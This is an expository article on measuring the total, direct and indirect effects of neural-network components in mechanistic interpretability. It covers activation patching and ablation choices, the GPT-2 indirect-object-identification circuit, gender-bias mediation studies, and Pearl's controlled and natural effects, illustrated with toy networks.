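# Total, Direct and Indirect Effects of Components in Neural Networks

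## Components, replacements and roles that change

Total, direct and indirect effects measure how much a neural network's output depends on one of its components. They are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. A researcher runs the network, replaces one component's output with another value, and records how the network's answer changes. The total effect includes every resulting change. The direct effect excludes changes that travel through other components, and the indirect effect includes only those changes. The terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference that studies how a cause works through intermediate variables, or mediators. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace the method's popularity in interpretability to 2020, when Jesse Vig and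 colleagues used it to score individual neurons and attention heads.

The later parts of a network compute their outputs from the outputs of earlier ones, so overwriting an early part also changes what some later parts do. Occasionally, these changes compensate for most of the loss. A part's contribution is therefore not fixed, and different ways of measuring it can give very different answers.

### A transformer as a sum

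Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. A stack of layers follows. Each layer holds several attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feedforward network that works on each position separately. Every head and every MLP computes a vector from the current stream and adds it to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll the layers into a plain sum:

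final stream = embedding + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂ + …

Each attention term is the sum of the outputs of that layer's heads. A component is any part of the network whose output a researcher can replace, such as a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

After the last layer, layer normalization rescales the stream, and the unembedding matrix turns the result into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A further function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Suppose we care only about how strongly the model favours one token over another. Let w be the difference between the two tokens' vectors in the unembedding matrix, v₁, v₂ and so on the vectors in the sum, and s the factor by which normalization divides the stream. Then, apart from a constant,

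logit difference = (w·v₁ + w·v₂ + …) / s

For one run on one input, each component has its own share of the answer, w·v/s. That share can change when another part of the network changes, because v depends on the stream at the component's layer, including everything earlier components added, and s depends on the whole stream. Barez and colleagues treat normalization as a mere rescaling for a fixed input, a condition that matters when someone replaces an activation, since s can then change.

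### Clean and corrupted inputs

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, the indirect object's logit was higher than the subject's 99.3% of the time, and the average difference over all the sentences was 3.56.

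That gap is the logit difference, the usual output measure in this work. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to probability because components add to logits, whereas the same change in a logit can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Taking a difference also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally. But a replacement that damages the model tends to flatten all its preferences, and if the model favoured the wrong name, this flattening raises the logit difference and looks like an improvement.

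To isolate the information that a behaviour needs, researchers compare a clean input that elicits the behaviour with a corrupted input that has the same form but lacks that information. Wang and colleagues replaced the three names in the prompt with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", which keeps the grammar and removes the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed only the second "John" to "Mary", so that "John" becomes the right answer. The choice of corrupted input limits what an experiment can find, because comparing two prompts identifies only the components that respond to the difference between them. A component that detects that some name should come next behaves the same way on all of these prompts, so the comparison misses it.

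### Replacing a component's output

Ablation means replacing a component's output with an uninformative value, and researchers differ on what counts as uninformative. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. It needs no second prompt, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation. They used mean ablation instead, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. Averaging removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Averaging over IOI sentences would have kept the fact that one name occurs twice, which is half the solution, so they averaged over the sentences with three unrelated names. Resample ablation uses the component's value on one other input, typically the corrupted twin.

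Copying a value from one run into another is also called activation patching or interchange intervention, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats these as a single operation. An older variant does without the twin prompt and makes a corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token swaps. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with token swaps. In GPT-2 small, noise gave a negative score to a head that appears helpful from other evidence. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text never produces, but they call their evidence tentative.

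Other replacements carry some of the same risk. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying reward models, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found experimentally that a wide range of intervention methods often produce activations that differ from natural ones, and that these can activate circuits that would otherwise be inactive.

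Patching can be done in two directions. In noising, the researcher runs the model on the clean input, replaces the chosen component's activation with the one saved from a run on the corrupted input, and checks whether the behaviour degrades. This tests whether the component's clean value is necessary for the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted input, replaces the component's activation with its saved clean value, and checks whether the behaviour recovers. This tests whether the clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

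Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why corrupting components in a clean run (noising) and restoring them in a corrupted run (denoising) can give different results. If a component C gives the right output only when A and B both have their clean values, corrupting either one breaks the output, but restoring either one alone does not repair it. If C needs only one of them, corrupting either alone does no harm, and restoring either alone repairs the output. Noising components one at a time therefore misses redundant components, while denoising them one at a time misses components that work only jointly.

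For both noising and denoising, an effect is the output with the component's clean value minus the output with the replaced value, so a positive effect means the clean value raises the output. This is the untouched clean run minus the patched run for noising, and the patched run minus the untouched corrupted run for denoising. Zhang and Nanda, who denoise, also divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences, so that 1 means full recovery. Wang and colleagues report the change that patching causes, so they report a drop for a helpful head, which is a positive effect under the convention here.

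### Two small networks

These quantities are easy to work out by hand in two toy networks. Each network has a single input u, which is 1 for the clean input and 0 for the corrupted one, and its output stands in for the logit difference.

The backup network:

A = 2u
B = 0.7 × max(0, 2u − A)
output = A + B

The gate network:

A = 2u
G = u
output = A × (1 + G)

| Network and run | A | B or G | Output |
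|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, clean (u = 1) | 2 | B = 0 | 2 |
| Backup, corrupted (u = 0) | 0 | B = 0 | 0 |
| Backup, u = 1 with A set to 0 | 0 | B = 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Gate, clean (u = 1) | 2 | G = 1 | 4 |
| Gate, corrupted (u = 0) | 0 | G = 0 | 0 |

In the backup network, B depends on both the input and A. When A falls below 2u, B makes up 70% of the shortfall, a fraction close to what researchers have measured in a real model. On the clean input, B = 0.7 × max(0, 2 − 2) = 0. On the corrupted input, 2u and A are both 0, so B is 0 again. Someone who recorded B only on these two runs would have good reason to consider it irrelevant. But if A is set to 0 while u stays at 1, B becomes 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and the output is 1.4 where one might have expected 0.

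The gate network contains no backup, because G depends only on u and keeps its value whatever happens to A. G instead changes how much A affects the output. Each unit of A adds two units to the output when G is 1 and one unit when G is 0. Products of this kind occur in transformers, since an attention head multiplies the vectors it copies by weights that it computes from the residual stream.

### Modular equations and modular roles

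People call a system modular when they can change one part and leave the rest alone. Calling a neural network modular involves two claims, and only one of them is safe to assume.

Judea Pearl, whose work supplies much of the formal theory of causation, represents a causal system as a set of equations, one per variable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, he treats an intervention that sets a variable X to the value x as replacing the equation that determined X with X = x and leaving all the other equations unchanged. The philosopher James Woodward works with a related notion of a "surgical" change. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), Pearl's rules for calculating the results of interventions would not exist without the property that the other equations stay unchanged.

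A neural network's equations are modular, meaning that one can be replaced without changing the others. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small feedforward network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the hidden activations and Y is the output. Setting a neuron in H₂ to zero replaces the equation for H₂ but leaves f₃ the same, because the network's weights do not change during the experiment.

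Not everyone agrees that causal systems in general are like this. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues against a closely related thesis, that every effect in a causal system has its own cause through which it can vary separately. Her counterexample is a toaster whose rack is bolted to its lever, so the rack moves exactly with the lever and no separate cause can move the rack alone. The objection has little force against a network running as software, because a line of code can overwrite any activation.

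The unsafe claim is that components have modular roles, meaning that a component's contribution to the output stays the same when researchers intervene on other components. In the backup network, the equation B = 0.7 × max(0, 2u − A) holds both before and after A is removed, so B's contribution rises from 0 to 1.4. A's role in the gate network isn't modular either, because its contribution depends on G. *Causation and Manipulability* makes the general point that in nonlinear systems the change a cause produces depends on the values of the other causes, so a statement of its effect has to specify those values.

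Biologists have run into the same difficulty. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes how, in zebra finches, suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing at once, whereas permanently damaging it causes only a temporary deficit. The response to an intervention combines what the target does with how the rest of the system reacts, and a single measurement does not separate the two. *Position* (2026), a critique of causal claims in interpretability, notes that activation patching tacitly assumes, among other things, that the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits, such as B in the arithmetic example.

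### The heads behind the IOI task

GPT-2 small contains something similar. Wang and colleagues traced its IOI behaviour to 26 attention heads, working backwards from the logits with path patching, a technique that replaces a value along chosen routes only. Together the heads carry out a procedure that a person could follow: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the one that remains. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token's position a large weight, and "9.6" stands for head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. The groups are:

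- Previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) copy information about the first "John" to the position after it.
- Duplicate-token heads (mainly 0.1 and 3.0) attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition.
- Induction heads (mainly 5.5 and 6.9) produce the same signal from the information that the previous-token heads supply.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) carry the signal to the end of the sentence and reduce the name movers' attention to "John".
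- Name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.
- Negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) attend to names as well but write against them, which lowers the logit difference.
- Backup name movers (eight heads, among them 9.0 and 10.10) do little for the answer in an ordinary run and copy the name once researchers knock out the name movers.

The backup name movers relate to the name movers roughly as B relates to A, though their behaviour is more varied than in the toy example. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two favour the subject, "John".

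## The total effect of a component

In GPT-2 small, the backup name mover heads do little until the name mover heads are removed, so the measured effect of the name movers depends on whether the experiment lets the backups respond. The total effect includes this response, because every later layer recomputes from the altered residual stream.

Pearl's notation makes this precise. The expression do(C = c̃) stands for an intervention that sets C to the value c̃ . Let Y(x) be the output on input x, and let Y(x | do(C = c̃)) be the output on the same input under that intervention. The total effect of C is then

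TE(C) = Y(x) − Y(x | do(C = c̃))

Measuring the total effect of each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes one clean run and 144 patched runs per prompt. Published figures are usually averages over many prompts.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, show that an ablation experiment measures a component's total effect. Their definition compares two interventions, one that sets the component to the replacement value and one that sets it to its ordinary value. The second intervention changes nothing, so the ordinary run can replace it. They subtract in the opposite order, which makes a helpful component's effect negative.

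The subtraction matters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Pearl himself uses "causal effect" for the whole distribution of the outcome under an intervention, which mixes the contribution of the variable with that of every other cause. In the backup network with A set to 0, the output is 1.4, and all of it comes from B. Only the difference from the clean output tells us anything about A:

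TE(A) = 2 − 1.4 = 0.6

In the gate network, A has the same equation and the same clean value, but setting it to 0 changes the output from 4 to 0, so its total effect is 4. A component's total effect therefore depends on the network, the input and the replacement value.

Woodward's yes-or-no counterpart to the total effect is the total cause. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X alone would change Y. *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"* gives a diagram of neurons in which one neuron is a total cause of another's firing without being a direct cause. A total cause can have a measured total effect of zero. Suppose that B made up all of the shortfall instead of 70%. Setting A to 0 would leave the output at 2, but setting A to 3 would raise it to 3, because B can add to the output but never subtracts from it. A would still be a total cause, but a researcher who tried only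 setting A to 0 would miss it.

### Two vocabularies for one experiment

Papers on language models use "total effect" and "indirect effect" for different quantities, because they disagree about what the cause is.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) use an example from Pearl in which a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their health. The drug is the cause and the aspirin is a mediator. In a language model, they treat a change to the prompt as the cause and a neuron or attention head as the mediator. McGrath and colleagues instead treat the change to the component as the cause and everything computed after it as a potential mediator.

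In the earlier run where u stays at 1 and A is set to 0, its value on the corrupted input, the output falls by 0.6. This drop is A's total effect on the output. It is also an indirect effect of the input, the part of the input's influence that passes through A.

| Backup network | Input as cause | Component as cause |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | u, from 1 to 0 | A, from 2 to 0, with u kept at 1 |
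| Mediator | A | B |
| Total effect | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 |
| Indirect effect | 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 | 2 − 3.4 = −1.4 |
| Direct effect | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The indirect effect is 0.6 in the left column and −1.4 in the right. The −1.4 comes from keeping A at 2 while giving B the value it takes when A is removed, which raises the output to 3.4. The direct effects come from holding the mediator at its clean value. The mediator is A in the left column and B in the right.

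Researchers use both vocabularies. Mueller and colleagues, whose survey builds on the input-as-cause tradition, define a component's indirect effect as the output when the component has its normal value minus the output when that value is replaced, which is the formula for TE(C) above. The meaning of "indirect effect" in an interpretability paper therefore depends on what the researchers changed and which parts of the network they let respond. Below, the component is the cause unless the text says the input is.

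### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues studied which parts of a model carry gender stereotypes from the prompt to the prediction. They worked mainly with five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to about 1.6 billion parameters, and used two kinds of prompt.

One set of prompts filled 17 templates with 169 professions, giving 2,873 prompts such as "The nurse said that". Bias was measured as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it. In the worked example, "he" gets 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. The intervention replaces the profession with a word whose definite gender goes against the stereotype, here "man". The probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rises to 13.1. The total effect of this change of input is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. A positive value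 means that the ratio rose, so the change moved the model away from the stereotype.

To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron, at the profession word's position, to the value it takes when that word is "man". To measure its direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

The other prompts came from Winobias and Winogender, two datasets for testing how models resolve pronouns. One example is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The intervention changed "she" to "he", and the mediators were the attention weights that each head assigns from the pronoun to earlier words, so the experiments did not directly overwrite the head's output vector.

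| Model | Total effect of the input change, Winobias | Total effect of the input change, professions | Sum of single-neuron indirect effects, professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 0.07 | 0.12 | |
| GPT-2 distil | 0.12 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.25 | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.77 | 116.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.75 | 96.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.05 | 225.2 | 2.9 |

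The untrained model shows almost no effect, so the bias comes from training. On Winobias, larger models are generally more sensitive to the pronoun, but the effect sizes partly reflect how the researchers chose examples, because they dropped every prompt with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. On all 160 prompts, the total effect for GPT-2 small is 0.115 instead of 0.249. The trend with model size mostly holds without the filter.

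A few components had most of the influence. On Winobias, changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads together matched the effect of changing all 144, and the first six heads that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. On the professions prompts, changing 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing them all, and most of those neurons were in the embedding layer and the first hidden layer. Many of the other components reduced the indirect effect while others increased it, which is partly why a small set can match the whole.

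The indirect effects of individual heads added up to within 0.7% to 11.3% of the effect of changing them all at once. For neurons the sum was far too small, at 4.0 against 112.3 in GPT-2 small, and Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons act synergistically. Some of that gap is expected because the measure is a ratio of two probabilities, which is the exponential of a logit difference, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. For example, ten neurons that each added 0.45 to the logit difference would each raise the ratio by 57%, for a sum of 5.7, but together they would raise it by about 89 times its baseline value.

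They also found that the total effect of the input change was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised them because the models are highly nonlinear. The sum is exact if a component's indirect effect is the same when measured on the original prompt as on the altered one. To check this, they plotted the two measurements against each other across all heads and Winobias examples. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an R² of 0.78, so the condition held well on average but less well in individual cases. For all neurons at once the result is trivial, because they changed every neuron at the profession word, and the input change could not affect the output any other way.

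Their finding is about those heads on those prompts and need not hold elsewhere. In the backup network, the direct and indirect effects add up to much less than the total effect. The input's total effect is 2, but its direct effect is 0 and its indirect effect through A is 0.6. This is an example of interaction, because B compensates for a missing A only when u is 1, so changing A's value changes the output by 0.6 on the clean input and by 2 on the corrupted one.

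The concentration in a few heads also appeared in two other models that, like GPT-2, predict text from left to right. Results for BERT and its relatives, which fill in masked words, varied with how the researchers scored continuations.

### Finding the heads that carry a task

Ranking attention heads by the effect of replacing them has become a standard way to decide which ones to study. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li, et al., 2023) used this method to find how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For example, given pairs of words and their opposites, a model supplies the opposite of a new word.

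Their corrupted prompts kept the example words but shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated anything. For each head, they proceeded as follows:

1. Average the head's output over ordinary prompts for the task.
2. Run the model on a prompt with shuffled answers, and put that average in place of the head's output.
3. Subtract the probability of the correct answer without the replacement from the probability with it.

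They call this difference the head's causal indirect effect, and they call its mean over all tasks and prompts the average indirect effect. If we treat the head as the cause, the difference is a total effect in the corrupted run, because every later layer recomputes. It is a denoising measurement, and it uses probability, whereas the IOI studies use the logit difference.

The 10 highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, are mostly in the early and middle layers. The sum of their average outputs for a task is called a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream at layer 9 raised accuracy on shuffled prompts from 39.1% to 90.8%, averaged over six tasks. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly when it saw proper examples. The result without examples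 gives the ranking some independent support, because the scores came from a different kind of prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the ranking by removing heads. They computed the same score in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, chose heads on some tasks and tested them on others. Replacing the high-scoring heads with their average outputs reduced accuracy much more than doing the same to induction heads, which earlier work had credited with in-context learning. When they removed induction heads but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, models above 1 billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as when they removed random heads.

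The score is a better guide to which heads matter than to how much they matter. As models grew, the gap between the effects of removing function-vector heads and removing induction heads widened, but the scores showed no clear trend with size. Llama 2's function-vector heads, for instance, had low scores but still mattered when removed.

Researchers have since applied the method to models that process images. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) computes each head's average indirect effect separately for each spatial or visual relation and builds a vector from the 10 heads with the highest averages. Performance peaked with 6 to 12 heads and declined with more, which the paper attributes to noise from less informative heads.

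### The replacement value changes the answer

The total effect depends on c̃, the replacement value the researcher chooses. In the backup network on the clean input, setting A to 0 gives an effect of 0.6. Setting it to 1, the average of its clean and corrupted values, gives 0.3. Setting it to 3 gives −1, as though A were harmful. Averaging A over clean inputs only gives a replacement of 2, which leaves A unchanged, so the effect is 0.

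Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can damage a prediction. It deletes whatever the component had encoded about the input. It can also give later layers misleading input, so that they may process the prompt as if it were a different one or end up in a state that never occurred in training. They call this second effect spoofing and argue that a measure of importance should capture only deletion.

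Their alternative is to replace the component with the constant that gives the model the lowest expected loss, which they search for by gradient descent. No replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower expected loss, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average over the constants it might pick, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. Any additional loss from a method such as zero ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

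The damage from a replacement is how far it moves the model's predictions from those of the intact model. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, replacing the median head or MLP layer with the best constant caused 33.0% as much damage as using the mean, 17.7% as much as using a value resampled from another IOI prompt, and 11.1% as much as using zero. Zero ablation thus made the median component look about nine times as important as the best constant did. It also changed the ranking of components. The rank correlation with the effects from matched counterfactual prompts was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for the best constant.

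The best constant isn't enough to determine what a component does, because the constant depends on the set of prompts. If every prompt in the set has u = 1, the best constant for A is 2, and A appears useless although it supplies the whole output. The larger figure from zero ablation is still a correct total effect, since it measures what happens when the component outputs zero. It is misleading only if read as the amount of information lost.

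Other researchers have run into the same problem. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which cuts models down to the components that one task needs, found zero ablation too aggressive because the smaller model needed more components to perform well than it did under mean ablation. McGrath and colleagues resampled from 15 other prompts and saw large differences between replacements.

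Comparisons between groups of components can depend less on the ablation method than the individual effect sizes do. Yin and Steinhardt's result held when they used zeros or the output of a randomly chosen head in place of the average. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation to check whether the findings depend on the method.

### What a total effect supports

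The total effect of a component is how much the network's output changes when someone replaces the component with a particular value on a particular kind of input and the rest of the network responds as usual. This is the right quantity for an engineer deciding whether to prune a head or switch it off in a working model, because it includes any compensation by other heads, which the engineer needs to take into account.

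A component's total effect is weaker evidence about what the component does without intervention. In the backup network, A supplies the entire output of 2 on the clean input, but its total effect is 0.6. Because of backup behaviour like B's, McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding from a weak ablation effect that a component is unimportant.

A component can have a large total effect without writing the answer itself, because the total effect doesn't distinguish between the routes by which a component influences the output. In the gate network, setting G to 0 on the clean input cuts the output from 4 to 2, a total effect of 2, although G affects the output only by multiplying A. Similarly, much of the effect of the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small passes through the name movers.

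Total effects also need not add up to the output. On the clean input, the total effects of A and B in the backup network are 0.6 and 0, which add up to much less than the output of 2. In the gate network, the total effects of A and G are 4 and 2, which add up to more than the output of 4. To measure the 2 that A itself writes in the backup network, the experimenter has to stop B from responding.

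## Direct effects: controlled and natural

To measure A's direct effect, the experimenter holds the mediator B at some value while A changes, and the result can depend on that value. The controlled direct effect is the result when B is held at one value, chosen in advance, in every run. The natural direct effect is the result when B keeps the value it had on that input before A changed.

The distinction comes from epidemiology, where researchers wanted to know how much of a treatment's effect bypasses an intermediate variable, such as blood pressure. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that the most common method, statistically adjusting for the intermediate variable, can give biased answers. It also defined the pure direct effect, which *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) adopted and renamed the natural direct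 effect.

### The drug and the aspirin

Pearl's drug that causes headaches, and so leads patients to take aspirin, shows how the definitions differ. Let Y(t, m) be a patient's outcome with treatment t (1 for the drug, 0 for no drug) and aspirin intake m. Let M(t) be the amount of aspirin that the patient would choose to take under treatment t. Then

total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

controlled direct effect at m = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

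natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

The controlled direct effect is the difference in a patient's outcome with and without the drug when a doctor prescribes the same dose of aspirin in both cases. For the natural direct effect, the patient receives the drug but takes as much aspirin as he would have taken without the drug. For a population, each effect is an average over patients.

Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he gets the drug, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. If recovery counts as 1 and no recovery as 0, and aspirin alone does not cure him, his effects are:

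| Effect of the drug | Comparison | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total | drug and aspirin, against neither | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Controlled direct, with aspirin | drug and aspirin, against aspirin alone | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Controlled direct, without aspirin | drug alone, against neither | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Natural direct | drug alone, against neither | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The natural direct effect is 0 because this patient takes no aspirin when he doesn't get the drug, and without aspirin the drug does nothing for him. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe aspirin with the drug needs both controlled effects. The natural effect measures how much of the patient's recovery came from the drug alone, given his usual habits. Pearl calls the controlled version prescriptive and the natural version descriptive.

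Woodward's yes-or-no counterpart is the direct cause. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all the other variables in the set stay fixed at some values. In other words, X has a non-zero controlled direct effect for at least one setting of the mediators. The drug is therefore a direct cause of this patient's recovery, even though its natural direct effect is 0. Whether something is a direct cause can depend on the set of variables. If the pill works only by raising the drug's concentration in the blood, it is no longer a direct cause once the set includes that concentration.

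### The same definitions for a component

In a network, the component plays the part of the drug, and the later components that might respond to it play the part of the aspirin. Let c be component C's value in the ordinary run on input x, c̃ its replacement, M the later components, and M(x) their outputs in that ordinary run. Then

CDEₘ(C) = Y(x | do(C = c, M = m)) − Y(x | do(C = c̃, M = m))

NDE(C) = Y(x) − Y(x | do(C = c̃, M = M(x)))

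The first term of the natural effect is the output of the ordinary run. McGrath and colleagues define a layer's direct effect the same way, apart from the sign, by resetting every other variable except the output to its value on the same prompt.

Lowering A from 2 to 0 in the gate network, with G held at g, changes the output from 2(1 + g) to 0. The controlled direct effect of A is therefore 2(1 + g). In the backup network, with B held at b, the output changes from 2 + b to b, so the effect is 2 for every b.

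| Network and held value | Output with A = 2 | Output with A = 0 | Controlled direct effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, G = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gate, G = 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gate, G = 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Backup, B = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Backup, B = 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2 |

Pearl points out that in linear systems, the controlled direct effect does not depend on the value at which the mediator is held. The backup network is not linear, because B's equation contains a maximum, but holding B fixed overrides that equation. Only a sum remains, so A has the same effect for any value of B.

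On the clean input, G is 1 and B is 0, so the natural direct effect of A is 4 in the gate network and 2 in the backup network, as already shown in the table. For a single prompt, the natural direct effect always equals the controlled direct effect with the mediators set to the value m they have on that prompt, because the intervention is the same. The only difference is whether the researcher reads m from the ordinary run or chooses it.

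The difference between controlled and natural direct effects matters when researchers average over prompts. On the gate network's corrupted input, G is 0, so restoring A from 0 to 2 has a natural direct effect of only 2. The same change has a natural direct effect of 4 on the other input, so the average is 3. A controlled effect equals 3 only if the researcher holds G at 0.5, a value that G takes on neither input.

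Pearl gives a general formula for such averages in simple cases:

average natural direct effect = sum over m of (average controlled direct effect at m) × (share of cases in which the mediator would be m without the treatment)

The formula holds only if the treatment's effect at a given m doesn't depend on which m a person would naturally have. Suppose half of all patients always take aspirin, and the drug cures them only if they do. The other half never take aspirin, and the drug cures them only if they don't. When patients follow their own habits, all of them recover with the drug and none without it, so the average natural direct effect is 1. If a doctor gives everyone aspirin, or forbids it to everyone, the drug cures only half of them. The controlled direct effect is 0.5 in both cases, so the formula gives 0.5 instead of 1.

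Prompts can differ both in the later layers' activations and in how a component's effect depends on those activations. When researchers fix the later layers at one set of activations for every prompt, those activations may suit some prompts much better than others. The average controlled direct effect then reflects the mismatch between the fixed activations and the prompts as well as the component's contribution.

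### Indirect effects and subtraction

The natural version has a matching indirect effect. For the drug, it is Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)): the patient doesn't get the drug but takes the aspirin that he would have taken with it. Any change in his health must then come from the aspirin. For a component, the researcher first records what the later components output when C has its replacement value. She then leaves C alone and inserts those recorded outputs:

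NIE(C) = Y(x) − Y(x | do(C = c, M = M(x | do(C = c̃))))

In the backup network, this gives 2 − 3.4 = −1.4, the indirect effect through B in the earlier comparison of vocabularies.

The indirect effect has no controlled version. Holding a variable fixed blocks the paths that pass through it, but a direct path has no intermediate variable to hold fixed. As Pearl explains, no choice of fixed values can remove the direct effect and keep the indirect one.

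Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not generally give the indirect effect. In the gate network, A has no influence on G, so none of A's total effect of 4 passes through G. Yet the subtraction leaves 4 − 2 = 2 at g = 0, 0 at g = 1 and −4 at g = 3, so the remainder depends on the value of g that the researcher chooses. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, note that researchers define a controlled indirect effect by subtraction only where the cause and the mediator do not interact, meaning that the controlled direct effect is the same at every m. The backup network meets that condition, so subtraction gives its indirect effect, 0.6 − 2.0 = −1.4.

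Subtracting the natural direct effect is safer, but it doesn't always give the natural indirect effect either. For the drug, the total effect minus the natural direct effect is

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

The remainder is what the extra aspirin does for someone who has the drug, and the natural indirect effect is what it does for someone who doesn't. For the patient who needs both, the remainder is 1 and the natural indirect effect is 0. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, treats both as legitimate but different quantities. The remainder is the part of the response that would disappear if the mediator could not change, and the natural indirect effect is the part that the mediator's change would produce by itself. Some authors define the indirect effect as the remainder, so that the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. Pearl objects that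 comparing the remainder with the direct effect is misleading, because the remainder describes a change in the opposite direction, from treatment to no treatment.

### Direct logit attribution

In a transformer, researchers can calculate a natural direct effect on the logits without a second run. At the last token position, where the model predicts the next token, the logit difference is a sum of contributions divided by the normalization scale s. Let R be the sum of w·v over the embedding and every component except C. In the ordinary run,

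Y(x) = (w·c + R) / s

Now replace c with c̃ and hold every other component's output and the scale at their values from the ordinary run. R and s stay the same, so

Y(x | do(C = c̃, all else held)) = (w·c̃ + R) / s

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

NDE(C) = w·(c − c̃) / s

When the replacement is zero, the direct effect becomes w·c / s, the component's own contribution to the answer. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. They take the dot product of w and c, the vector that the component wrote at the last position, and divide by the recorded scale s. One ordinary run is enough to compute this number for every component.

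McGrath and colleagues did the derivation for a Chinchilla-family model with about 7 billion parameters. They used the logit of the model's top token minus the average logit over the vocabulary, rather than a logit difference. The model's final normalization divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain, which w can absorb. Because they resampled replacements from other prompts, the term w·c̃ / s remains. They consider it negligible as long as the other prompts don't favour the same token.

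The derivation treats the scale s as a mediator and holds it fixed. This is a choice, because replacing c also changes s. Suppose that w·c is 20, R is 10 and s is 10, so the logit difference is 3. Deleting C with the scale fixed leaves 10 / 10 = 1, a direct effect of 2. If s instead falls to 8 because the stream is shorter, the logit difference is 10 / 8 = 1.25 and the effect is 1.75. Recomputing the normalization therefore measures the component's contribution plus its influence through the scale. Both figures are valid, but papers that handle the scale differently can report different "direct effects" for the same head.

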